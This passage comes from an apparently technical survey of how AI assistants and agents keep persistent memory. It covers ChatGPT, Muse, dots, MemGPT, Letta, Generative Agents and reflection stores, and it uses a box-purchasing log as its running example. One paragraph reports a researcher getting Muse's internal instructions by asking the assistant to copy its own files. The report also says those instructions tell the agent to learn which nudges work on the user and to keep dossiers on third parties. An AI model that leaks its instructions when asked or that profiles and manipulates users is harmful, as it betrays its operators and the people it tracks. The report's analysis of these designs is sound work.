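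For the first aim, it describes questions that the model can answer well only by recalling facts about the user. In its example, a diver asks what to buy for "my photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the diver's camera, underwater housing and two kinds of flash, and recommends a part that fits. The second aim covers cases such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas, and the third covers questions whose right answer has changed over time.

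The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's score on recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its score on preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score on staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Despite these large gains, the newest system still fails about one in six recall questions and a quarter of questions that depend on time.

The tests grade only answers, so a system could recall the diver's camera correctly and get full marks even if its profile also contained false or needless statements unrelated to the question. A higher score is good evidence that memory has become more useful to the user, but weak evidence that the store is accurate as a whole.

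OpenAI's main example of how dreaming keeps memories current also shows how it could introduce an error. After the planned date passes, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user stated only the plan, so unless a later chat or email confirms the trip, the second sentence is inferred from the date. It is false if the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT.

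Preferences can also concern other people. One of OpenAI's examples is the instruction "don't bring up Stan again". ChatGPT has to keep some record of Stan to follow that instruction in later chats. The "Don't mention this again" button similarly makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place.

### Rival assistants and memory import

Other companies added memory to their assistants over the same period, and Gaertner traces how they advertised it. Google introduced "Saved info" in its Gemini assistant in November 2024, and in February 2025 it promoted Gemini's ability to refer to past chats. Microsoft announced Copilot Memory on 4 April 2025, six days before ChatGPT's chat-history profile was announced. Meta released an app "built to get to know you" at the end of April.

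The advertising changed as well. In 2024, OpenAI offered to save users from repeating information. The following April, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner concedes that marketing copy does not explain how a system works. In ChatGPT's case, though, the new language coincided with a change in the write rule, from notes that users mostly asked for to conclusions that a background process drew about them.

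In March 2026 Google launched a tool for moving memories from another assistant into Gemini. As Google's demonstration shows it, the transfer has three steps:

1. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant.
2. The old assistant writes out what it remembers about the user.
3. The user pastes this text into Gemini and clicks a button to add it.

The pasted text in the demonstration describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. A system assembled it from remarks made over months of chats, so, as Gaertner points out, nobody wrote it.

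Like the 2025 extractions, this way of moving memory relies on the old assistant's report of its own memory, which can omit or invent details. The original profile and the chats behind each statement stay with the old company, and Gemini receives only the conclusions. If the old profile had wrongly inferred that the user was a vegetarian, the new one would start with the same mistake and no conversation to check it against. The transferred text can also include anything the old assistant wrote about the user's friends or colleagues.

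### Personal agents that work through the user's accounts

Meta and OpenAI both released personal agents in September 2026. These agents read mail and calendars, browse the web and make purchases on the user's behalf, so much of what they handle comes from other people.

Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that its agent, Muse, will remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending out invitations. These restrictions are the same kind of fact as the sister's nut allergy in the classification above. The launch post does not mention how Muse organises such facts, and refers readers to two companion posts on the agent's design and safety.

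TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes the agent's internal instructions. Under them, Muse updates pages every hour on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user met each person, their shared interests, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night. Meta wants it to infer goals the user has never stated and to learn which prompts work on that user. One example in the instructions is a note that the user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM.

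Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained Meta's instructions for Muse by asking the assistant to copy its own files, and gave them to the magazine WIRED. Citing WIRED's report, Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* lists the sections of each person's page: facts, history, the relationship, things in common, open threads, and ways to strengthen the relationship. Muse can keep pages on the user's family, partners, friends and colleagues, and on people the user merely follows. Meta instructs Muse to use the evidence it has and to leave a gap rather than invent a detail.

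These instructions are better evidence than the ChatGPT printouts of 2025 because any user can open the files containing them in Muse's file browser, and Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. They show what Meta tells Muse to write, but not how much the pages actually contain. Amanda Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, asked her own Muse what information it had about her. It mentioned her job, her home and her three children, but gave no names for people outside the household. She had connected few accounts and told it little, and she was relying on the agent's own answer.

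Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's cloud, and Meta says that no other user's agent can reach it. Some of what Muse learns still leaves the machine, because each agent has instructions to remove names and other identifying details from its "lessons", such as when nudges persuade best, and then share them. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. An inventory of a Muse account should therefore list the pooled lessons as a separate store, which the user's file browser would not show in full.

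OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot, the company's term for its agents, that tracks what a salesperson has promised each prospect and flags deals that have gone quiet. Such a dot routinely uses facts about named people other than its user. The example does not establish that the dot stores these facts, since it could read them from email or a sales database each time.

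Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, have their own memory. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that it works differently from ChatGPT's. Users can ask a dot not to use something, but they cannot delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, they have to delete the whole dot, which does not affect ChatGPT's own chats, files and memories.

The two stores also overlap. A dot can use information from earlier ChatGPT conversations, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*, and it can carry context from ChatGPT into the workplace chat service Slack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. When it has no task, it does its own research in the connected apps. OpenAI limits it to reading at such times, so it cannot send messages, but it can still come across new facts about other people. A dot can therefore draw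 on its own memory, the user's ChatGPT memory and every connected account.

### What a user profile keeps from the purchasing log

Suppose the company's buyer uses a consumer assistant to help with the ordering and describes each session of the purchasing log in an ordinary chat. In session 1 the buyer asks the assistant to remember the minimum of 50 boxes, and never makes such a request again. Sixty unrelated chats follow. The table lists what each design would then be expected to hold in memory, based on its documented behaviour. It leaves out the chat history, which still contains everything.

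| From the log | Saved memories | 2025 profile without saved memories | 2026 ChatGPT | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar replaces Dana | Nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps Omar as the current contact | A page for each of them |
| The minimum falls from 50 to 30 boxes | 50, now wrong | Probably nothing | Probably 30 | Probably 30 |
| 4,800 euros passes; 5,200 euros waits | Nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps a spending limit, without the amounts | Uncertain |
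| The portal wants a cost-centre code | Nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps, as part of the buyer's work | Uncertain |
| The buyer | Nothing | Handles purchasing and asks about approvals | A few sentences under "work" | Goals, habits and the best time for a reminder |

Right after session 4, the 2025 profile would have contained every word the buyer typed about all four sessions, including both names and both amounts. Sixty chats later, those messages would have left the recent list, and only the summaries would remain.

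Those summaries tend to record that the user is interested in a subject but omit the details. Willison had asked many questions about databases, and his summary said he was curious about database performance but included none of the answers he had received. A summary of the purchasing log would probably lose its details too. It might record that the buyer often deals with approvals, which is true but wouldn't help with the next order.

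An assistant building a profile can also record a company procedure as a fact about the user. The second signature in session 2 came from some company rule or habit, but a system that writes sentences about its user could easily turn this into "You can spend up to 5,000 euros without approval". That sentence ties a guessed threshold to the buyer personally. If the buyer moves to another department, the assistant may apply the limit there, while the colleague who takes over the box orders starts with no record of it.

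## Paged memory in MemGPT and Letta

The maker of a consumer assistant decides most of what goes into a user profile, but in a paged memory, the model that holds the conversation makes many of these decisions itself by calling tools that move text into and out of its context window. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design. Letta, the agent framework that grew out of that work, has since changed much of the design, but both systems keep the complete messages in a database, so an agent built on either one retains far more than its context window holds.

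### The comparison with an operating system

A computer's main memory is faster than its disk but holds less. When programs need more main memory than there is, the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, to the disk and brings them back when a program needs them, so the memory seems larger to the program than it is. Packer and colleagues treated the context window as the main memory and databases outside the model as the disk. The version of GPT-4 they used could read 8,192 tokens at a time, or about 140 messages by their estimate, so a long conversation soon exceeded that limit.

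MemGPT differs from an operating system in ways that affect what is retained. An operating system automatically returns exactly the data it moved, whereas in MemGPT the model selects which facts to save, puts them in its own words, and usually has to start a search before it can read older text again.

MemGPT divides its memory into five parts, three inside the context window and two outside.

| Part | Location | Contents | What changes it |
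|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Context window | How the memory works and how to call its tools | Nothing during use |
| Working context | Context window | A fixed-size block of key facts about the user and the agent's own persona | The model's tool calls |
| Message queue | Context window | Recent messages and tool results, after a summary of older ones | MemGPT's software |
| Recall storage | Database | Every message to and from the model | MemGPT's software |
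| Archival storage | Database | Texts of any length, such as notes or documents | The model's tool calls, or a developer's upload |

Text in the working context is pinned, meaning the model reads it on every turn. To change it, the model writes a function call, which MemGPT checks and carries out. If the working context is full, the model gets an error message and has to make room. Search results from the two databases arrive a page at a time, so one search cannot fill the context window. The model can run several searches in a row before replying.

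### One overflow, step by step

An ordinary program, the queue manager, tracks how full the window is. In the example settings Packer and colleagues give, it issues a warning when the window is 70% full and flushes it at 100%, removing 50% of the window. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens, and session 1 of the purchasing log is a long discussion with Dana about box sizes and prices. She states the minimum order of 50 boxes near the start.

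1. At 5,600 tokens, or 70% of the window, the queue manager adds a warning to the queue that it will soon remove messages.
2. The model now has a chance to save facts. It writes in the working context that Dana acts for the supplier and that the minimum is 50 boxes.
3. The conversation continues until the text reaches 8,000 tokens.
4. The queue manager removes the oldest messages, about 4,000 tokens of them. Dana's statement of the minimum is among them.
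5. MemGPT generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages, and puts it at the front of the queue.

These are possible token counts at each stage:

| | System instructions | Working context | Summary | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the warning | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 3,800 | 5,600 |
| At the flush | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 6,100 | 8,000 |
| After the flush | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 2,100 | 4,100 |

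Packer and colleagues estimate that a message averages 50 tokens. At that length, the model has at most 48 messages between the warning and the flush, which removes about 80 messages.

The model doesn't have to act on the warning. If it saves nothing, the minimum order stays in the context window only if the summary includes it, and the summary becomes less reliable with every flush because MemGPT summarises it again. Suppose the summary is always 400 tokens long, divided in proportion to the length of the text it covers. At the second flush, it covers the old 400-token summary and 4,000 tokens of newly removed messages, so the old summary gets 400 × 400/4,400, or about 36 tokens. After a third flush, the same material gets about 3. A good summary would give an important fact more room than small talk, but in session 1 it may not be obvious that a minimum order will matter months later.

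Messages removed from the context window still exist, because the queue manager writes each message to recall storage as well as to the queue, and the copy in recall storage stays there indefinitely. After the flush, recall storage still contains everything Dana wrote, though the context window might contain only one line about her.

The model can find those messages again by searching, but it may stop too early. When Packer and colleagues had MemGPT answer questions from a large set of Wikipedia articles, the model often stopped paging through search results before reaching the end.

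### The deep memory retrieval test

The test that made MemGPT's reputation measured whether an agent could answer questions about old conversations. Packer and colleagues used an existing collection of chats in which people played consistent characters over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For a sixth session, a language model wrote a question that one speaker could answer only by remembering the earlier chats. A second model, instructed to be generous, marked each answer right or wrong.

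GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was worse at calling functions, improved only from 38.7% to 66.9%.

The comparison favoured MemGPT because it could search the full text of the five sessions, while each model on its own was given only a lossy summary. Packer and colleagues also told MemGPT to give its best guess, but told the models without it to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information.

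In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model scored 78.6% with summaries of each session and 94.4% with the whole conversation in its context window, slightly more than MemGPT. Their own commercial memory service, a rival to MemGPT, scored 94.8%, so putting the whole conversation in context worked about as well as either memory system. Each conversation had at most 60 messages, or about 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens a message, which would have fitted in GPT-4's context window even in 2023.

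The test is now mainly of historical interest, though it shows that raw messages can contain answers that a poor summary omits. It provides little evidence about whether the model saves the right facts, because the answers were in recall storage regardless of what the model saved.

Packer and colleagues ran another test that is more relevant to the pinned facts. The agent wrote an opening message for the next session, and they measured how closely it matched a description of the other speaker's character. With GPT-4, MemGPT scored 0.868, compared with 0.800 for an opener written by a person. They found that storing information in the working context was essential to this. The agent had evidently retained details about the other speaker, although a message could score well by mentioning many such details even where a person would have been more tactful.

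### Letta's blocks and background agents

Letta divides the working context into blocks. It describes each block as having a label, a value (the text itself), a size limit and an optional description of its purpose. Two blocks come from MemGPT, `human` for facts about the user and `persona` for the agent's own character. A developer can add others, make a block read-only, or attach one block to several agents. If one agent writes about a supplier in a shared block, that text appears in the context window of every agent that has the block.

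Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* lists tools that insert text into a block, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block. Archival and recall storage work much as they do in MemGPT, but eviction is gentler. According to *Compaction (summarization)*, Letta by default summarises the oldest 30% or so of the messages, or more if that does not free enough space, and limits the summary to 50,000 characters.

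According to Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents*, a database keeps all messages, tool calls and reasoning, even after they leave the context window. If the purchasing agent once reasoned that Omar might be easier to bargain with than Dana, that speculation could stay in the database even though the agent never saved it as a fact.

The model decides what to put in a block, and it can leave out something essential. *Agent Memory: Characterization and System Implications of Stateful Long-Horizon Workloads* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, reports adding instructions for each task so that Letta would store symbols such as category labels exactly rather than summarise them. A summary might also lose an exact string such as a cost-centre code. The testers also had to cap the number of tool calls for models that ran locally, because these could make hundreds of duplicate calls.

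Blocks can also capture more than stated facts. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested whether systems that had read part of a person's autobiography could predict how that person would reason in situations described in the rest. Letta's self-edited block scored higher than the detailed profile the study proposed. The comparison covered only three people, and the researchers added it after the main study, so it is weak evidence that Letta is better. It does suggest that a block can hold a usable picture of how somebody thinks, which may include many inferences the person never stated.

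*Entity-Collision* (2026), which promotes a competing design, points out that the model rewrites a block in place with no built-in undo, so the earlier text can be recovered only from the chat history. *Beyond Recall*, however, says that Letta keeps a history of edits to blocks but does not record where each fact came from. An auditor might therefore see that the minimum order had changed but not which message caused the change.

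In April 2025 Letta moved memory editing to a second agent. According to Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a MemGPT agent had to converse and manage its memory at the same time, which could make it slower and less reliable, and its memories could become disorganised because it added them bit by bit. In the new arrangement, the primary agent talks to the user and can search old messages, but has no tools for editing its own memory blocks. A "sleep-time" agent rewrites them in the background, often with a stronger model, since nobody is waiting for its reply. With this background consolidation, the agent that wrote an entry may not have taken part in the conversation it is based on.

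Letta calls its current version of this process dreaming, the name OpenAI also uses for its own. According to Letta's *Memory*, dreaming can start after a set number of steps or when Letta summarises the context window, and a developer can switch it off. If it starts only when Letta summarises, short conversations may never trigger it, just as they may never trigger OpenClaw's notes.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the source code of Letta Code, Letta's coding agent, and 11 other projects. They found that Letta Code's background review keeps corrections, preferences and workflows. The default template for the `human` memory also covers the person's motivations and frustrations, which is more than a coding agent needs to fix a bug. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so their findings cover the model's instructions for what to record, not the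 contents of users' memories.

### MemFS and its version history

In February 2026 Letta introduced a new form of memory for its coding agent, stored as text files under version control. It is now called MemFS, and Letta's *MemFS* states that all Letta agents use it. An earlier version of that page said that agents on Docker servers still used the older memory blocks, so an auditor should check which form an installation has.

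Files at the top level of the MemFS memory folder, such as `persona.md` and `human.md`, are pinned in the context window. Other folders stay out of it until the agent needs them, and an index file named `MEMORY.md` helps the agent find the right one. Older agents keep their pinned files in a folder named `system/`. The agent reads and edits all these files with ordinary file tools. Conversation history is stored separately, so copying the memory folder does not copy the messages.

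When a user runs the `/init` command, a new agent can read past sessions from two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and add what seems useful to its memory. Letta's *initializing-memory* (2026), which gives the instructions for this step, tells the agent to treat those sessions as "YOUR past experience, not someone else's data". That may help the agent behave consistently, but it obscures provenance, because a fact that another program recorded can look like something the agent learned itself. The instructions reserve the pinned files for lasting knowledge, such as preferences, rules and known pitfalls, and exclude temporary matters such as current tickets. They also tell the agent to keep a detail when in doubt.

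MemFS uses Git, a version-control program that software developers use to track changes to code. Git saves the files as a series of commits. Each commit preserves the state of the files at one moment, with the time, an author and a short message about the change. Suppose that after session 1 a file contains these two lines:

- Supplier contact: Dana
- Minimum order: 50 boxes

After session 4, the agent changes them to Omar and 30 boxes and commits the edit. The current file no longer mentions Dana, but the earlier commit still contains both old lines. Comparing the two commits shows what the agent removed and added, and when. Users can compare them in Letta's web app, as Letta's *Memory & dreaming* explains, or with Git.

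The Git history lets an auditor see what the agent's memory contained on the day it placed a particular order, which is a great improvement on a block that the model overwrites. But the history records edits, not the events behind them. A commit may not identify the supplier's notice that caused the change, and if a background agent made the edit, the edit may be dated later than the notice. Git also keeps no trace of a change that the agent made and reversed between two commits.

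Deleting a line or a whole file creates another commit, and the old text stays in the earlier ones. Removing it from the history takes a separate procedure. Nothing loads old commits into the context window automatically, but an agent that can run Git commands can read them, so they count as persistent memory too.

For agents that Letta hosts, the history is stored in a repository on Letta's servers and in a copy on each computer where the agent has worked. Letta's *MemFS* reference also documents timestamped backups, which the agent makes before it reorganises its files. Merging duplicates can therefore reduce the number of current entries while adding another complete copy of the old ones.

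### The purchasing log in each tier

Suppose the purchasing agent uses MemGPT or Letta's MemFS, and the model follows its instructions sensibly. After session 4, its memory would probably look like this:

| Status | In MemGPT | In Letta | Contents from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned | Working context | Files at the top level | Omar is the contact; the minimum is 30 boxes; orders need a cost-centre code; perhaps an approval limit of 5,000 euros |
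| Archived | Archival storage | Files in indexed folders | Records of the orders for 4,800 and 5,200 euros, if the agent saved them |
| Raw messages | Recall storage | Conversation history | All four sessions, including Dana's minimum of 50 and the portal's error message |
| Earlier versions | No separate store | Git history | Dana as the contact; the minimum of 50 boxes |

The cost-centre code is a good candidate for pinning because the agent needs it for every order and the portal's behaviour is a known pitfall. Whether the 5,200-euro order has its second signature matters only for a short time, so it belongs outside the pinned files.

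Pinning the approval limit is riskier because the limit is only a guess from two orders. The agent sees the guess on every turn, so it has little reason to look up the two order amounts in the archive or the raw messages. Pinning the amounts instead would take hardly any more space.

Pinning also makes a missed update more harmful. Suppose the pinned minimum is still 50 when the user asks for 40 boxes. The notice of the new minimum is in the raw messages, but the agent would have to treat the pinned note as possibly wrong before searching for it. An outdated minimum in an archived file would do harm only if the agent opened that file.

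Pinned facts also stay in the context window when the agent talks to other people. A Letta agent can hold separate conversations with many users at once, and according to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, its memory is shared across them. If the company let the agent negotiate directly with a second supplier, the agent would have the first supplier's terms and Omar's name in its context window while writing to the competitor. The company could move each supplier's terms to a separate folder, but the agent could still open the wrong one. Giving each supplier its own agent, with no shared memory, would keep the terms separate more reliably.

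## Reflection stores that turn observations into conclusions

A paged memory mostly keeps what people wrote and what the agent noted as it worked. In a reflection store, a model also periodically rereads many entries, draws conclusions from them and saves those as new entries. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design to run 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles a computer game. Each character was an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and was meant to behave believably. Several commercial memory services now do something similar with real customers and colleagues.

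### The memory stream and its retrieval score

Each agent in Smallville has a memory stream, a list of records in plain language. Each record has a description, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. Most records are observations, for example that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria is studying for a chemistry test. The agent's plans and conclusions go into the same list.

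The stream soon grows too long for the context window, and summarising all of it led to vague answers. The system therefore scores every record against the current situation:

score = *α*₁ · recency + *α*₂ · importance + *α*₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The parts are:

- **Recency** is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the record. It halves about every 138 hours.
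- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the system creates the record. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and of the current situation.

The system rescales each part of the score so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the parts together. The highest-scoring records that fit go into the context window.

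Suppose the purchasing agent uses this formula, its sessions are a week apart, and in session 5 the user asks for 40 boxes. The table shows scores for three records. The importance and relevance figures are invented, and the rescaled values are in brackets. Creating a record counts as its first retrieval.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
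| The minimum is 50 boxes (session 1) | 672 | 0.034 (0) | 4 (0) | 0.80 (1) | 1.00 |
| The portal rejected an order without a code (session 3) | 336 | 0.186 (0.38) | 6 (1) | 0.50 (0) | 1.38 |
| The minimum is 30 boxes (session 4) | 168 | 0.431 (1) | 4 (0) | 0.80 (1) | 2.00 |

For the portal record, for example, the rescaled recency is (0.186 − 0.034) / (0.431 − 0.034) = 0.38.

The new minimum ranks first only because of its recency, since the two statements have almost the same wording. If the agent looked up the old minimum while reading the supplier's notice in session 4, both records were last retrieved 168 hours ago, and they tie at 2.00. The model can then tell which minimum applies only from the creation dates.

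### How a reflection happens

The system adds up the importance of the latest observations and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day. An agent that only orders boxes would take longer, because at an average importance of 5 it needs more than 30 observations. A reflection then goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes the three most salient questions they could answer.
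2. The system uses each question as a query and retrieves relevant records, including earlier reflections.
3. The model infers five "high-level insights" from these records and cites the numbers of the records that support each one.
4. The system saves each insight in the stream, with pointers to the cited records.

One reflection was that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15", where the numbers cite the memories that support it. Since a reflection can cite earlier reflections, the conclusions form a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract claims above them.

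These conclusions changed the agents' answers. Without reflections, Klaus said he would like to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he named Maria, who shares his interest in research. Park and colleagues also had 100 people rank interview answers by believability. On a rating scale like those used for chess players, the full system scored 29.89 and a version without reflections scored 26.88. This is good evidence that reflection makes characters more convincing, though the conclusions they draw about people can still be false.

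### Why the conclusions are mostly about people

Smallville's software sends each agent a record of every character and object within sight, so much of each agent's memory stream concerns other agents. The stream also includes some opinions from the start, such as the memory of John, who runs the pharmacy, that his neighbour Sam is kind. When John sees somebody and has to decide whether to react, the system searches his stream for memories about his relationship with that person.

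The importance ratings have a similar effect. The rating prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a mundane event and a break-up as an example of a very poignant one. A purchasing agent with the same prompt would probably rate a quarrel with Dana above a missing cost-centre code, although the code affects every order. The quarrel would then score higher in later searches and make the next reflection happen sooner.

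Reflection turns such events into claims about character and relationships. For example, the model proposed asking what relationship Klaus and Maria have, and any answer is a counterparty fact even if neither of them stated it. Gossip can enter in the same way. In one conversation, Tom told Isabella that Sam was out of touch with the community. Her stream can correctly record that Tom said this, but a later reflection might keep the judgment of Sam without recording that it came from Tom.

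### How knowledge of others spread

At the start, only Sam's agent had a record of his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella's had a record of her Valentine's Day party. After two game days, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. Park and colleagues checked each agent's claim to know by looking for the conversation behind it in the agent's memory stream, and found that none was invented.

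They also asked every agent about every other agent, before and after. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents.

Of 453 answers about whether an agent knew of another, 6 (1.3%) were false. The agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for office, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by an eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Park and colleagues give no rate for such embellishments and did not measure how many reflections about other agents were true, so the 1.3% can't serve as an error rate for conclusions about character.

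### What later systems changed

Newer systems differ from Smallville in what starts a reflection, how they link conclusions to evidence and how they revise those conclusions. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes Hindsight, which stores the agent's opinions separately from facts about the world, the agent's own experiences and neutral summaries of people and things. Honcho, a memory service for developers, keeps a separate set of conclusions for each pair of observer and observed, so two agents can hold different views of Dana. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* documents AgentCore Memory, a service that draws lessons from completed tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces, as a research preview, a scheduled review of past sessions that Anthropic, too, calls dreaming.

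| System | What starts it | Link to the evidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Total importance above 150 | Pointers to the cited records | Adds new reflections beside the old ones |
| Hindsight | A question that calls for a judgement | A short rationale and the names involved | New facts change a confidence score, and sometimes the wording |
| Honcho's pattern search | 50 new conclusions, 8 hours since the last run, then an hour of quiet | At least two source conclusions for each pattern | Deletes outdated conclusions and writes new ones |
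| AgentCore Memory | The end of an episode, such as one completed request | No list of episodes among the documented fields | Extends existing reflections or adds new ones |
| Anthropic's dreaming | A schedule | The old memory store, which stays intact | Builds a new store, with human review if the developer wants it |

These triggers matter when an auditor plants a test fact. Honcho draws direct conclusions from each message as it arrives but looks for patterns only in the later runs. A test that produces 20 conclusions about Dana won't start such a run by itself, so finding no inferred traits the next morning would prove little.

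Hindsight's separate store for opinions is an improvement, since an auditor can see at once that an entry is a judgement. But the opinion record has no field for pointers to facts, so in that respect it is harder to check than a reflection in Smallville. The data format in an earlier version of Honcho's guide does list the premises next to each deductive conclusion.

For revision, Hindsight looks for opinions that involve the same people or things as a new fact, or that resemble it in meaning. A model then classifies the fact's effect on each opinion. If *c* is the opinion's confidence and *α* is a fixed step, the new confidence is:

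- *c* + *α* if the fact reinforces the opinion
- *c* − *α* if it weakens the opinion
- *c* − 2*α* if it contradicts the opinion
- *c* if it has no bearing on it

The result always stays between 0 and 1. Hindsight reached 91.4% on LongMemEval, but Latimer and colleagues gave the agent a neutral personality for this test because the benchmark measures factual recall. The score is evidence that Hindsight can retrieve facts, but it doesn't show whether the agent's opinions are fair.

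Anthropic's version is the easiest to undo because it leaves the original memory store in place. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads that store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes its results to a new store. An auditor can compare the two stores, but the old one still holds a copy of whatever the new one leaves out.

AWS uses reflection mainly to learn procedures, such as which combinations of tools work. HKU SPACE's *Build agents to learn from experiences using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore episodic memory*, a repost of an article by AWS staff, reports a test on customer-service tasks. In retail, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks in at least three of four attempts without memory, 43.4% when it could look up past episodes and 55.7% when it could look up reflections. In the airline tasks, which have stricter rules, the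 figures were 24%, 43% and 41%. Reflections were much more useful than episodes in retail but slightly less useful in the airline tasks, which is a good reason to keep both.

Even procedural lessons can come from people's behaviour. In AWS's example of a support agent, the memory records which phrases lead to successful conversations. A developer can have reflections draw on many customers at once. AWS warns that this has privacy implications and suggests reflecting on each customer separately where privacy is a concern.

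### From two late replies to an unreliable person

Suppose the purchasing log also contained 20 replies from Dana, 18 of them within a day. Of the other two, one answered a Friday request from 16:30 on Monday at 11:00, and one answered a Tuesday request on Thursday. A reflection store could turn these two events into a judgement in a few steps:

| Stored statement | What the step adds |
|---|---|
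| Dana answered Friday's request on Monday and Tuesday's on Thursday | Nothing, since the emails show the times |
| Dana answered late twice | A standard for what counts as late |
| Dana often answers late | A guess about her other replies |
| Dana is unreliable | A trait that also covers deliveries, prices and promises |

The first of the two replies may not even have been late, because most of the 66 hours fell on a weekend.

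The retrieval score makes the later steps more likely. The model might rate an on-time reply 2 for importance because it is routine, and a late reply 6. If the system then retrieves four of Dana's replies, both late ones could be among them. Half of the replies the model reads would then be late, compared with 10% of all her replies.

Newer systems only partly prevent this. Honcho looks for personality traits and requires at least two source conclusions, which the two late replies would supply. It bases its confidence on the number of supporting observations, which leaves out the 18 prompt replies. In Hindsight, the conclusion would also depend on the agent's configured personality, so the same two late replies could lead one agent to conclude that Dana is busy and another that Dana is unreliable. In an example from Latimer and colleagues, an agent set to be trusting and empathetic judges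 remote work a net benefit, while one set to be sceptical and detached concludes from the same facts that remote work puts performance at risk.

In Hindsight, later evidence could at least change the opinion's confidence score. If the score started at 0.6 and *α* were 0.1, one reply that contradicted the opinion would lower it to 0.4. But after Omar replaces Dana in session 4, the agent receives hardly any new facts about her, so the score stays the same. If Dana later moves to another supplier, the agent might treat her first offer there with suspicion.

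Acting on a conclusion can also create evidence for it. Du points out that an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and that these entries influence its later decisions. If the agent starts giving Dana shorter deadlines because it considers her unreliable, she will miss more of them.

Conclusions about procedures are easier to correct than conclusions about people. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes reflection based on the model's own knowledge from reflection that uses feedback from the environment or other agents. Reflexion, for example, saves comments on failed tasks. If the purchasing agent wrongly concludes that the portal no longer needs a cost-centre code, the next order fails and reveals the mistake, but no single event would show that the agent was wrong to conclude that Dana is unreliable.

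### What an evidence pointer protects against

With pointers, an auditor who finds "Dana is unreliable" can open the cited emails and see that the claim rests on two replies, one of them sent after a weekend. The auditor can also trace the inferred 5,000-euro approval limit back to the two order amounts. If the date on one email turns out to be wrong, a program can find every conclusion that cites it.

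But the model chooses which records to cite. It cites Dana's two late replies and not the 18 prompt ones, so anyone checking the claim needs to search for all of Dana's replies. A citation may be real and still not support the conclusion. Citations also don't make the agent check the evidence, because the system can retrieve the conclusion without the emails behind it.

Counting a reflection's pointers can overstate the evidence for it. If "Dana answers slowly" and "Dana misses deadlines" both rest on the same two emails, a third conclusion that cites both also rests on only those two emails. An auditor should therefore follow the pointers to the original observations and count each one once. If the company deletes its old emails but keeps the reflections, nobody can check the conclusions.

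The purchasing agent can order boxes on time using an entry such as "2 of Dana's 20 replies took more than a day, so ask for quotes three working days ahead." This is as useful for planning as a view of Dana's character, and it can be checked against Dana's next 20 replies.

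## Skill libraries that keep working procedures as code or instructions

A skill library stores procedures that an agent can reuse, as program code, written instructions or both, whereas a reflection store collects statements, many of them about people. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early example, Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Agents that do office work now use skills too, and those skills can contain facts about a company's suppliers and rules that appear in none of the agent's notes.

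### How Voyager writes and stores a skill

In Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into better tools. Voyager acts in the game by running short JavaScript programs, which GPT-4 writes. One task goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4, in a role called the curriculum, proposes a task that suits the agent's current state, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. In a separate call, GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt asks for generic, reusable code and includes relevant programs from the library.
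3. Voyager runs the program and collects error messages and feedback from the game, for example that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots.
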